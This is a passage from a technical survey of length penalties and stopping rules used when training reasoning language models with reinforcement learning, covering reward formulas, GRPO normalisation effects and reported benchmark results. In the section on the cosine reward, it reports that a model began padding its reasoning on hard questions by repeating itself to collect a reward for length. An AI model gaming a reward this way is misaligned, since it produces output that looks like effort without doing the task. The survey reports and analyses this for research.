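The mean and standard deviation are for the lengths of the correct answers, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In the example, the mean is 3,000 tokens and the standard deviation is about 1,633. The 1,000-token answer is 1.22 standard deviations below the mean, where the sigmoid is 0.23. With a strength α of 0.4, its penalty is 0.09 and its reward is 0.91. The penalty is 0.20 for the average-length answer and 0.31 for the longest. The wrong answer's reward is 0 whatever its length.

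Since α is below 1, a right answer of any length gets a higher reward than a wrong one. Arora and Zanette also analyse the penalty mathematically in a simplified setting. They assume that the model can learn any probabilities over a fixed list of responses to each question, and that each list includes a right answer. Under these assumptions, the model that maximises the penalised reward gives a shortest right response to every question, so the penalty does not reduce accuracy.

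This argument depends almost entirely on its assumptions. A model that could learn any response to each training question separately could memorize the shortest right one, which may be the bare answer with no reasoning. In practice, it matters whether the model can still find the answer to a new question with less reasoning, and the analysis doesn't address that.

The formula also needs a special rule when only one rollout in the group is right, because the standard deviation is then zero. There is no other right answer to compare its length with, so any sensible rule would put little pressure on the model to be brief on its hardest questions.

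### Scaling the penalty by difficulty

Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, make that protection for hard questions explicit. Their Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) uses the share of the group that is right, *p*, as a measure of how easy the question is for the model at that moment. Their paper defines the length term in two different ways, once as the length of the trace and once as a constant. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, write it in plain tokens:

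$$R = C - \beta\, t \max\left(p, \frac{1}{G}\right)$$

where *G* is the number of rollouts in the group. (The abstract of *Just Enough Thinking* describes the penalty as inversely related to the success rate. The formula does the opposite, as the method requires.) In the example *p* is 0.75. With β at 0.0001, one of the values that Nohara and colleagues tested, each thousand tokens costs 0.075. The right answers earn 0.925, 0.775 and 0.625, and the wrong one −0.15.

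In a group of 16, the penalty per token is 16 times as large on a question the model always solves as on one it never solves. The penalty can also partly correct itself, because if shorter reasoning lowers the model's success rate on a question, the penalty on that question falls too.

However, the success rate reflects how the model does with its current amount of reasoning. If the model solves a tricky problem every time because it checks its work every time, ALP treats the problem as easy and penalizes those checks most heavily. Xiang and colleagues included the 1/*G* term so that even unsolved questions carry some penalty. As a result, when every rollout in a group is wrong, the shortest scores highest, and the model is trained only to reach wrong answers in fewer tokens on the questions where it most needs to try something new.

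The penalty's effect depends heavily on β. Xiang and colleagues used 0.0000001 for their main 1.5-billion-parameter model. If their length term is measured in tokens, the 5,000-token answer in the example would lose less than 0.0004. Even that may matter, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify very small differences. With a much larger β of 0.0001, a right answer to the example question would score below zero once it passed about 13,300 tokens, and could then score below a short wrong answer.

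### Penalizing short wrong answers

All the penalties described so far either ignore the length of wrong answers or give long ones a lower reward, though L1-Exact also penalizes wrong answers that are shorter than the target. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a cosine reward that instead scores long wrong answers higher than short wrong ones, which encourages the model to think for longer when it is unlikely to be right. Right answers still score higher than wrong ones, and short right answers score higher than long right ones.

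The reward follows one curve for right answers and another for wrong ones. Each is half a cosine wave running from a value $r_0$ at zero tokens to a value $r_L$ at the maximum length *L*:

$$R = r_L + \frac{r_0 - r_L}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{L}\right)$$

A rollout that reaches the maximum length gets a separate penalty. The table uses invented values. The maximum is 8,000 tokens, and as length increases, the reward curve for right answers falls from 1 to 0.5 while the curve for wrong answers rises from −1 to −0.5. The 2,000-token wrong answer scores −0.93, but it would have scored −0.57 at 6,000 tokens.

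Yeo and colleagues designed this reward mainly to control the growth of reasoning, rather than to shorten it. When they trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on correctness alone, traces grew until they hit the 16,000-token window, and accuracy fell. The cosine reward made both length and accuracy more stable in the 8-billion-parameter model. They found that lowering the reward for right answers relative to wrong ones made traces longer. They interpret this as learned risk aversion, since the model has to be more confident before answering is worthwhile.

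Rewarding length on wrong answers encourages padding, and with enough training the model began to lengthen its traces on hard questions by repeating itself. Meanwhile, it used the word "alternatively" less often, which the researchers took as a rough sign that it was trying fewer new approaches. They added a separate penalty for repeated phrases, which worked better when they applied it to the repeated tokens than to the whole rollout.

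*Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical model trained with a cosine reward. It reports that the model's responses also grew gradually longer, and suggests that this reflects more thorough reasoning. That may be so, but length alone isn't enough to tell thorough reasoning from padding.

### Weights and filters instead of a penalty

When training compares each rollout's reward with the group average, a length penalty inside the reward can make correct answers less likely. In the Kimi version of the example, the average reward is 0.75, so training would discourage the correct 5,000-token answer, which has a reward of 0.5.

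A method called DRPO avoids this by leaving the reward alone. As Nohara and colleagues describe it, DRPO gives each right answer a weight that shrinks with its length:

$$\omega = \exp\left(\frac{1 - t/L}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here λ is a constant, and smaller values favour short answers more strongly. The method then divides each weight by the total for all right answers in the group. With a maximum length *L* of 16,000 and λ at 0.2, the example's right answers would get about 55%, 29% and 16% of the positive training signal. The longest right answer gets the smallest share, but training never discourages it.

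Another method, GFPO, samples a large group of rollouts and trains only on the shortest. In the example, keeping the two shortest would leave one right answer and one wrong one, and the model would learn nothing from the other two. Nohara and colleagues tried keeping the shortest 8 of 16 on two small models, but responses grew longer than with no length control. They suspect that discarding long rollouts also removes the long wrong answers, from which the model could have learned to keep its responses short.

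The Kimi team also tried a filter without reinforcement learning. They sampled eight responses to each question and trained the model to imitate the shortest correct one.

### Three design choices

The eight penalties differ mainly in whether they apply to wrong answers, whether they depend on problem difficulty, and whether they still reward shortening a response that is already short.

| Penalty | Length of wrong answers | Difficulty of the question | Right answers that are already short |
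|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkPrune | ignored | ignored | left alone |
| DAPO | penalized near the limit | ignored | left alone |
| L1-Exact | penalized for missing the target | left to the user | lengthened if below the target |
| L1-Max | ignored | left to the user | left alone if far enough below the limit |
| Kimi k1.5 | penalized in the longer half of the range | indirect | shortened further |
| Arora and Zanette | ignored | indirect | shortened further |
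| ALP | penalized | explicit | shortened further |
| Cosine | short ones penalized most | ignored | shortened further |

One reason to penalize long wrong answers is that they waste a lot of computation. Another is that a model may need to learn from them, as the failed attempt to reproduce GFPO suggests. But a model can't know in advance that an attempt will fail, so the penalty also discourages the persistence that sometimes turns a long failure into a success. The Kimi rule never gives a wrong answer a bonus for being short. However, training compares rollouts with one another, and a short wrong answer still scores higher than a sufficiently long one, so the rule weakens the incentive to give up early without removing it. Arora and Zanette's rule removes that incentive but does nothing directly about long failures.

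The penalty can also depend on how training is going. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey of these methods, describes one called Short-RL that applies its penalty only to correct answers, or switches it off if accuracy in the current batch drops.

The group-relative penalties adjust to difficulty more than a fixed penalty per token does, but less than ALP. Suppose the four rollouts were ten times shorter on an easy question and ten times longer on a hard one. The Kimi rule and Arora and Zanette's would give exactly the same rewards in both cases, so one extra token lowers the reward a hundred times less on the hard question. This protects long reasoning where every attempt is long, but it encourages the same *proportional* saving on both questions, even though a much larger share of the reasoning on the easy question may be unnecessary. ALP also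 takes the success rate into account, so it can encourage a larger saving on the easy question, but only if the success rate is a good guide to how much of the reasoning is unnecessary.

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) highlight the last difference. A fixed limit affects only responses that exceed it, so the direct pressure ends once the model's responses fit. A penalty like Arora and Zanette's also pushes the model to shorten responses that are already well within any reasonable budget.

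ALP has no such end point, but its pressure to shorten responses weakens as they get shorter. With β at 0.0001, cutting a correct answer from 200 tokens to 100 raises the reward by at most 0.01. Under the Kimi rule with a weight of 1, the same cut could raise the reward by a full point if those were the longest and shortest rollouts in the group. Because the Kimi rule compares lengths within each new group, it keeps rewarding shorter responses as long as correct answers differ in length, even after the model has shortened its responses. The shortening is limited because rollouts that become too short start to be wrong.

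## When a charge per token tells a model to stop

The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token, which puts a price on thinking. Let *p*(*n*) be the chance that the model's answer is right if it stops after *n* tokens, and let *c* be the charge per token. If right and wrong answers both pay the charge, the expected reward for stopping at *n* is

$$R(n) = p(n) - c\,n$$

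One more token raises the chance of a right answer by *p*(*n* + 1) − *p*(*n*) and costs *c*. The model should therefore keep thinking as long as

$$p(n+1) - p(n) > c$$

With a charge of 0.0001 per token, another thousand tokens are worth generating only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than ten percentage points. The tokens already generated don't affect this decision, because the charge for them applies whether or not the model stops.

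Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in a decision from further thinking, minus a penalty for that thinking. A computation has a positive benefit only if it might change the decision, so a check that could overturn an answer is worth something even when it confirms the answer.

Looking only one token ahead works if each token helps less than the one before. This condition often fails, since a check might take 300 tokens and change the answer only at the end. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) shows that a rule that looks one step ahead tends to stop too early for this reason. It can stop where the best policy would continue, but never the reverse. The full rule compares stopping now with the best plan for continuing.

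They also prove that the best policy uses, on average, no more tokens than the largest possible gain divided by the charge per token. A model that is already 90% likely to be right can gain at most 0.1, so at a charge of 0.0001 per token it should think for no more than another 1,000 tokens on average.

### A worked example

Suppose the chance of success after *n* tokens is

$$p(n) = P\left(1 - e^{-n/1000}\right)$$

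*P* is the accuracy that the model would approach with unlimited thought, and each further thousand tokens closes 63% of the remaining gap. Real curves flatten too. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, stopped Qwen3-14B at various points on 500 multiple-choice exam questions and read off its answer. Its accuracy was 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% with a limit of 512 tokens, 70.8% with 2,048 and 76.6% with 8,192. The first 512 tokens gained more than the last 6,144. (The example's curve starts at zero, which suits competition problems better than multiple choice.)

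Because the gains in the example shrink steadily, the one-token rule gives the right answer. The model should stop where the slope of the curve equals the charge:

$$\frac{P}{1000}\,e^{-n/1000} = c \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 1000 \ln\frac{P}{1000\,c}$$

A penalty can also apply only to correct answers, as Arora and Zanette's does. The expected reward is then *p*(*n*)(1 − *cn*). The factor *P* multiplies this whole expression, so it does not affect which length is best. The table shows both cases for a charge of 0.0001 per token.

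| *P* | Best length, charge on every answer | Accuracy | Best length, charge on right answers only | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2,200 | 0.80 | 2,180 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 1,100 | 0.20 | 2,180 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 2,180 | 0.09 |

A model charged for every answer should abandon the hardest question without writing a token, because even the first token raises its chance of success by slightly less than 0.0001, and later ones add less. If only right answers are charged, a failed attempt incurs no charge, so the model has no reason to give up early. The developer still pays for the computation, here 2,180 tokens on a question that the model gets wrong nine times in ten. ALP, which multiplies the charge by the success rate, has a similar effect. Ignoring its minimum charge, the best length is about 2,400 tokens for every *P*.

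Both versions give up accuracy by design. For *P* = 0.9, thinking for 5,000 tokens would bring the model's accuracy to 0.89, but its reward would be only 0.39, compared with 0.58 at 2,200 tokens. A fall in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.80 under this penalty may therefore be the result of training that worked perfectly.

When the charge applies to every answer, it reduces accuracy by ten percentage points for any *P* above 0.1, which is a ninth of the accuracy on the first question and a third on the second. A charge one-tenth as large would reduce accuracy by one point instead of ten, and the model would use 2,300 tokens on the hardest question.

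The charge lowers accuracy even more on questions that take a long time. Suppose *P* is 0.9 but progress is five times slower, so that 1000 in the formula for success becomes 5000. With a charge on every answer, the best length rises only to about 2,900 tokens, and accuracy falls to 0.40. Charging only right answers raises these figures slightly, to about 4,000 tokens and 0.49. In both cases the model stops early on a question that it could nearly always solve with enough tokens, because the charge for continuing would outweigh the added chance of being right.

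### One model for all questions

The example uses a separate reasoning length for each question, but training adjusts one set of weights across all the questions. The model can therefore vary the length of its reasoning only as far as it can tell the questions apart.

Suppose half the questions have a *P* of 0.9 and half a *P* of 0.1, with a charge per token on every answer. A model that can tell them apart uses 2,200 tokens on the first kind and none on the second, for an average accuracy of 0.40. A model that can't tell them apart does best with about 1,600 tokens on each, and its accuracy of 0.72 on the first kind and 0.08 on the second also averages 0.40. Recognising the hard questions saves about a third of the tokens, but under this penalty it also leads the model to stop trying on them.

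De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to train on the value of computation. Their reward for a trace is

$$R = \log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z)$$

The first two terms measure how much the trace *z* raises the model's log probability of the correct answer *y* to question *x*. The last term is a charge γ on the trace's length *l*(*z*). The logarithm matters for hard questions because raising the probability from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 40% to 80%. On the example's curve, the logarithm makes *P* drop out again, so even a uniform charge gives no reason to abandon a question because its ceiling is low.

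Two Llama base models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, each wrote four traces per question and then learned to imitate those with above-average reward. Compared with STaR, an older method that imitates every trace leading to a right answer, this method cut output by 23% in the smaller model and 32% in the larger one. Accuracy was slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error.

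To test whether the models had learned to reason selectively, the researchers compared trace lengths on easy questions, which the model could answer without reasoning, and hard ones. The smaller model's traces were 44% shorter than STaR's on easy questions and 26% shorter on hard ones. The larger model's were 31% shorter on both, so training had shortened its reasoning without making it more selective. All of these traces averaged about 200 tokens or fewer, so the result may not apply to models that write thousands.

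### Do models know enough to stop?

At each point in a trace, the rule needs estimates of both the chance that the current answer is right and the chance that the answer will be right after more thinking. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, show why both are needed. Two traces might each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, while the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first and a 25% chance in the second. Stopping now would make a correct answer more likely in the first trace and less likely in the second.

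There is good evidence that models carry the first estimate. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected traces from six open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and located each answer that a model reached along the way. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether each answer was right. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Every probe scored above 0.7 on new questions from the kind of test it had trained on, and the best scored above 0.9. For most probes, the predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of about 0.1 or less.

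The researchers used the probe to stop an 8-billion-parameter model early on competition mathematics. When they ended each trace at the first answer the probe rated at least 85% likely to be correct, the model used 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a threshold of 90%, it used 19% fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. Without the probe, then, the model kept working after its activations indicated that its answer was very probably right. That isn't so surprising, since it had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's long traces and nothing in that training rewarded it for stopping.

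The probes were much less reliable on unfamiliar questions. A probe trained on competition mathematics scored 0.84 on the same kind of problem but 0.63 on logic puzzles. It still scored 0.76 on the harder AIME problems, but its probabilities were off by 0.28 on average. A model that learned to use such a signal to decide when to stop on its training questions might stop at the wrong time on others.

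A confidence threshold is also the wrong stopping rule, because it ignores what more thinking would gain. On a question with a *P* of 0.3, a model's confidence should never reach 85%, so a threshold set there would let it run on indefinitely. Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) prove in *OS-Pruner* that even the best fixed threshold can do arbitrarily worse than the full rule. They trained a small add-on to decide when to stop, rewarding it for accuracy minus a charge per token, and report 20–60% shorter output with little loss of accuracy. The add-on also helped on a model that DRPO had already trained to be brief, which suggests that DRPO's length penalty had not taught that model to stop each trace at the right point.

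The second estimate, of how much further thought will help, is harder to obtain. Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2025), in *Re-FORC*, trained an add-on to predict how the expected reward changes with the number of additional tokens. Using these predictions to stop unpromising traces took up to 26% less computation than fixed cutoffs, at the same accuracy. The activations therefore seem to hold some of this information too, but being able to extract it with a separate predictor doesn't prove that the model uses it.

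Zhou and colleagues show how far the two estimates can diverge. At points where a 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the right answer, they inserted a false statement that it had made a mistake and that the answer was some other value. The model was right only 32% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 94% of the time when it could continue, almost exactly as often as without the false statement. A penalty that taught the model to answer as soon as it had a candidate would remove the tokens in which it recovers.

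Even perfect information about when to stop would mostly save tokens. Zhou and colleagues used the answer key to choose the best stopping point, which raised accuracy by 1.8 points for that model and 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, with 39% fewer tokens. Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, report much larger benefits from stopping with hindsight, an 8% gain in accuracy with 72% fewer thinking tokens. Their method could stop at the end of any sentence, whereas Zhou and colleagues checked only every 512 tokens, so *ThinkBrake* had many more chances to catch an answer that was right by luck. The models and tests also differed.

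### Where length makes a difference

In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the questions on which length matters. They sampled 64 responses to each question from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and compared accuracy at different lengths on the same question. On questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of its correct responses, and fell on both sides. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference to accuracy.

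If that is right, a model needs to recognise a middle band of questions, which is a subtler task than recognising hard ones. But by the paper's counts, that band held only 20 to 36 of the 500 competition problems, depending on the model. The researchers also left out questions with fewer than three correct responses, so the result doesn't cover questions that a model never solved. Where accuracy starts below 25%, it can't fall far. And as in any comparison of natural lengths, a long response may be long because it went wrong early.

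They also trained the models with almost the same penalty as in the worked example, a charge of 1/6,144 (about 0.00016) per token on every answer. Responses got shorter at every level of difficulty. Accuracy hardly changed on the hardest questions, fell slightly on the easiest, and often rose on those that the model had solved 25–50% of the time. The rule alone doesn't predict a rise. The model may have been thinking past the point where its accuracy peaked on those questions, but the comparison was with the model before any of this training, so the correctness reward could account for some of the gain.

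Longer training went badly for the two smaller models. After about 35 steps, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's responses suddenly became much shorter and its accuracy dropped, as if it had begun to give up on questions it could solve. In the 4-billion-parameter model, right answers kept getting shorter while wrong ones got longer, and more responses ended without any answer. A model following the stopping rule would not use extra tokens that way.

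He and colleagues then replaced the uniform length penalty with a rough test of whether length helped. For each question, they compared the shorter half of the group with the longer half. They penalized length only if the shorter half was more accurate, and rewarded it if the longer half was. Across four mathematics tests, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 57.4% with 6,907 tokens on average, compared with 54.8% and 7,767 tokens when they trained it on correctness alone. The test is noisy. When they repeated it with 8 of the 16 rollouts, the result matched only about three-quarters of the time on questions where the two halves of the full group had differed in accuracy.

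## How the learning algorithm changes what the penalty does

The stopping rule in the last section assumes that the penalty per token acts on the model at its stated size. But GRPO trains on advantages instead of raw rewards, which it computes by subtracting the group's average from each reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Both steps can change how strongly a length penalty acts on the model, and the division can make the size of the penalty irrelevant.

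### A tiny charge at full strength

Suppose all four rollouts for a question are right, and the developer charges 0.00001 per token, or 0.01 for every thousand tokens:

| Tokens | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 | +0.015 | +1.34 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | +0.005 | +0.45 |
| 3,000 | 0.97 | −0.005 | −0.45 |
| 4,000 | 0.96 | −0.015 | −1.34 |

Without the length penalty, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from this group. With the penalty, training discourages the correct 4,000-token answer more strongly than it would discourage a wrong answer in a group that was half right and half wrong, where a wrong answer's advantage is −1.

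A smaller charge makes no difference. For a charge *c* and lengths *t*, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{-c\,(t_i - \text{mean}(t))}{c\,\text{std}(t)} = -\frac{t_i - \text{mean}(t)}{\text{std}(t)}$$

and *c* cancels. *APR* (2026) derives this result for groups of right answers, with one qualification. GRPO implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the charge stops cancelling once it is small enough for that constant to matter. If the constant is 0.0001, a charge a hundred times smaller than the one in the table still gives the longest answer an advantage of −0.71.

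Arora and Zanette had this problem with their own penalty, which subtracts at most α from the reward for a correct answer. If every answer in a group is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, dividing by their standard deviation gives the shortest answer an advantage of √3, or about 1.73, whatever the value of α. When they trained with this division, responses shortened rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply, so they left it out of their method.

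A single wrong answer almost removes the effect. If a wrong rollout that scores 0 replaces the 4,000-token rollout in the table, the standard deviation rises from 0.011 to 0.42, because the gap between right and wrong accounts for nearly all of it. The three right answers get advantages of +0.60, +0.58 and +0.55. The same difference in length has about 1/38 of the effect it had before.

Under GRPO, a small length penalty acts mainly on groups in which every rollout is correct, and ALP is designed to produce a similar pattern. Such groups are common, since a model with a 95% chance of solving a question gets all 16 rollouts right 44% of the time. The pressure to shorten eases only after shorter reasoning has caused a mistake, and a habit of brevity learned on easy questions may spread to hard ones.

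The simplest remedy is to subtract the average and skip the division, which gives the small advantages shown in the third column of the table. Skipping the division seems to do little harm. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) compared training with and without it under a plain right-or-wrong reward, and found no clear difference in the model's ability to answer. Developers can also drop all-right groups from training, as DAPO does, but those are probably the questions where the model could cut the most reasoning.

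### Dividing by length

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al.) criticises GRPO's division by length because it weakens the push against each token of a long wrong answer. Under a length penalty, it also weakens the push against each token of a long right answer with a negative advantage. In the table above, each token of the shortest answer gets a push of +0.00134, and each token of the longest gets only −0.00034.

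Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), a corrected version of GRPO, removes the divisions by standard deviation and by answer length. These two changes affect a length penalty in opposite ways. Without the division by standard deviation, a small penalty has only a small effect in groups where every answer is correct. Removing the division by length means that a long answer scoring below average is discouraged more strongly, because each of its tokens gets the full update.

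The division by length is easy to overlook. Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source implementations they checked of PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula doesn't include it. When they used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had already received extra mathematical training, its scores and response lengths rose together, which a researcher could mistake for the model learning to reason at length. Dr. GRPO largely prevented the growth in length. A developer who adds a length penalty to a GRPO run may be using it partly to cancel a bias in the algorithm.

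### Right answers below the average

A strong penalty can also push a right answer below the group's average when other answers in the group are wrong, as the Kimi example showed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, give an example with three wrong answers and three right ones, which take 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens. Arora and Zanette's formula lowers the right answers' rewards from 1 to 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20. The group's average reward is then 0.255, so the advantage of the longest right answer falls from +1 to −0.17. Li and colleagues consider this the root cause of the accuracy lost to length penalties.

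Their example sets α to 1, the strongest possible penalty. With α at 0.4, the same answer would earn 0.68 and have an advantage of about +0.69. In their own tests of Arora and Zanette's penalty, they used groups of eight and an α of at most 0.2. At that strength, a right answer can fall below the average only if all eight are right, so the problem probably arose mostly on easy questions, where it is hard to avoid. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) notes that the advantages in a group sum to zero, so when nearly every response is right, some of the longer right ones may inevitably get negative advantages.

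DRPO avoids the problem by weighting right answers separately from wrong ones. Compared with the same method without length weights, it cut a 7-billion-parameter model's average response from 3,053 tokens to 1,502 and lowered accuracy by 2.6%. Arora and Zanette's penalty cut responses from 2,975 tokens to 1,841 and lowered accuracy by 7.1%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, DRPO shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses by 77% and lowered accuracy by 1.1%, but the losses were larger on harder tests. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the separate weighting, because DRPO also replaces GRPO with a different learning algorithm that may lose less accuracy when responses are shortened.

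Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analyse a reward of 1 − γ*t* for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. If *n* of the *G* rollouts are right and their average length is *L*, then before any division a right answer's advantage is

$$A_i = \left(1 - \frac{n}{G}\right) - \gamma\left(t_i - \frac{n}{G}L\right)$$

The formula multiplies *L*, the average length of the right answers, by the success rate before comparing each right answer's length with it. If a quarter of the rollouts are right and those average 4,000 tokens, each right answer is compared with 1,000 tokens, so one of average length counts as 3,000 tokens too long. Peng and colleagues call this the dilution of the length baseline.

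Dilution weakens the training signal for right answers. It lowers the advantage of every right answer in the group by the same amount, so the preference for short right answers over long ones doesn't change. The average advantage of the right answers is (1 − *n*/*G*)(1 − γ*L*). With γ at 0.0001, the signal is 40% weaker on a question that takes 4,000 tokens but only 5% weaker on one that takes 500.

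They name a second fault, difficulty-penalty mismatch, in which a fixed charge is too heavy for hard questions that need long reasoning and too light for easy ones. Their repair, DDCA, compares each right answer's length only with those of the other right answers, and multiplies the resulting penalty by the success rate. They trained R1-Distill, the 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 2,470 competition problems:

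| Training | Accuracy, GSM8K | Tokens, GSM8K | Accuracy, AIME 2025 | Tokens, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| GRPO with a fixed charge per token | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| DDCA | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |

DDCA did better than the fixed penalty on both tests. But the fixed penalty lowered accuracy by nine points on the easier GSM8K questions and by less than two on the AIME, the opposite of what the mismatch predicts. A more likely cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnifies the penalty when every answer in a group is correct, as happens with easy questions. Nobody has tested that explanation on these runs.

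Peng and colleagues also removed the two parts of their fix one at a time. Without the scaling by success rate, AIME accuracy fell from 26.5% to 21.9%. Without the separate comparison of right answers, it fell only to 25.4%. Responses also grew to 11,111 tokens in that second test, although the dilution theory implies that right answers should have been under too much pressure to be short. The evidence for adjusting to difficulty is therefore stronger than the evidence for dilution, though the AIME has only 30 problems, so these results call for caution.

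### When training collapses

In some runs, accuracy and length fall together until the model hardly reasons at all. Lee and colleagues studied this collapse by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 steps. Right answers earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short. The researchers then varied β, the weight of a second length term that applied only to wrong answers. The starting model scored 88.8% on MATH500 with 5,553 tokens. Each cell below gives accuracy and average tokens:

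| β | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, one run | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| 0, another run | 87.8%, 2,778 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that a length penalty on wrong answers is the main cause of collapse. Across their experiments, training collapsed in all eight cases with a continuous length signal on wrong answers and in one of the six without it. They argue that when every rollout in a group is wrong, only length distinguishes them, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the differences in length.

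They also claim, incorrectly, that the advantage grows without limit as the lengths converge. Their own formula gives advantages of exactly plus and minus one for a group of two, and no advantage in a group of 16 can exceed √15, or about 3.9. The problem is that the push toward shorter responses stays the same size however small the differences in length become, so it doesn't fade as responses get shorter.

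A more serious problem with the paper's explanation is that its printed formula for the runs with β above zero penalizes *short* wrong answers most, while its analysis assumes that long ones are penalized more. If the runs used the printed formula, pressure to shorten wrong answers can't explain those three collapses. A separate run with a plain length penalty on every answer, which does penalize long wrong answers, also collapsed, to 68.0% accuracy and 561 tokens.

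One of the two runs with no length signal on wrong answers also collapsed, as early as any of the others. All five runs in the table share the bonus for short right answers, which GRPO applies at full strength in all-right groups. Those groups are probably much more common than all-wrong ones for a model that starts at 88.8%. Lee and colleagues calculate that even on a question the model solves only 20% of the time, all 16 of its answers will be wrong just 2.8% of the time.

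Their remedy, ACOER, gives a brevity bonus only to right answers, and measures length against a budget that follows the recent average for right answers. It raises the bonus's weight by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and cuts it by 5% when accuracy has dropped by more than two points. ACOER finished with 88.4% accuracy on MATH500 and 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than the starting model. On level 5 problems, the hardest, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. How much the adjustable weight helped is hard to know, because ACOER keeps GRPO's division, so the weight cancels in a group where every answer is right, as the length penalty did in the first example. One of two runs with a fixed bonus for right answers also survived.

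### Better optimisation with a simple cutoff

Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) argue in *DLER* that researchers have blamed the penalty for problems that come from the optimisation. They used a hard cutoff at 4,000 tokens, the same kind of penalty as in ThinkPrune. Every correct answer within the limit earns the same reward, so the cutoff can't produce the negative advantages in the first example. But a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way with ordinary GRPO still grew steadily less accurate on AIME 2024.

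Part of the trouble was noisy rewards. Tightening the limit from 16,000 tokens to 4,000 raised the average reward variance within groups from 0.29 to 0.40, because the cutoff gave many sound attempts a zero. Liu and colleagues still subtracted each group's average reward but divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which is less sensitive to any one unusual group. With this change, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3% higher than under GRPO, with responses of about the same length.

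The model also stopped trying varied approaches. GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and tokens that go past the limit no longer contribute to the update. The limit affected only about 1% of tokens, but these included many uses of "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which often start a new line of reasoning. Raising the upper limit let training continue to reinforce these words when they led to right answers.

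Finally, the model could learn nothing from many groups because all 16 rollouts received the same reward. At the start, all 16 scored zero on nearly half the questions, mostly because they ran past the token limit. Later, all 16 scored one on about 40% of questions. The team discarded both kinds of question and sampled new ones until the batch was full. Without this step, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. With it, they first shortened and then grew to use more of the limit. The benefit more likely came from filling the batch with harder questions than from removing easy ones. The team suggests that the easy questions had been training the model to be too brief, but a group with equal rewards has advantages of zero.

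With all three changes, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses shrank by 69% on average over five mathematics tests, and its accuracy rose slightly on every one. On AIME 2024, its accuracy went from 55.4% to 55.6% while its responses shrank from 13,241 tokens to 3,230. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses shrank by 77%, and its AIME score rose from 29.8% to 34.4%. These comparisons are with the models before this training, and the same recipe without a cutoff might have raised accuracy further, so the results don't rule out that the cutoff reduced accuracy.

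The team then kept the training recipe and swapped in other penalties, including the cosine reward and L1-Max. None made the 7-billion-parameter model's responses both shorter and more accurate than the cutoff did, because a gain in one came with a loss in the other. This supports the claim that optimisation matters more than the shape of the penalty, at least for that model on mathematics.

The recipe worked less well on a stronger model, Nemotron-8B. With a 6,000-token limit, its responses shrank by about 55%, but its AIME score fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. The team attributes the drop in accuracy to public training questions that were too easy for the model. They recovered the loss by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled to 70%, to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7%, and its responses were still 46% shorter than the original model's.

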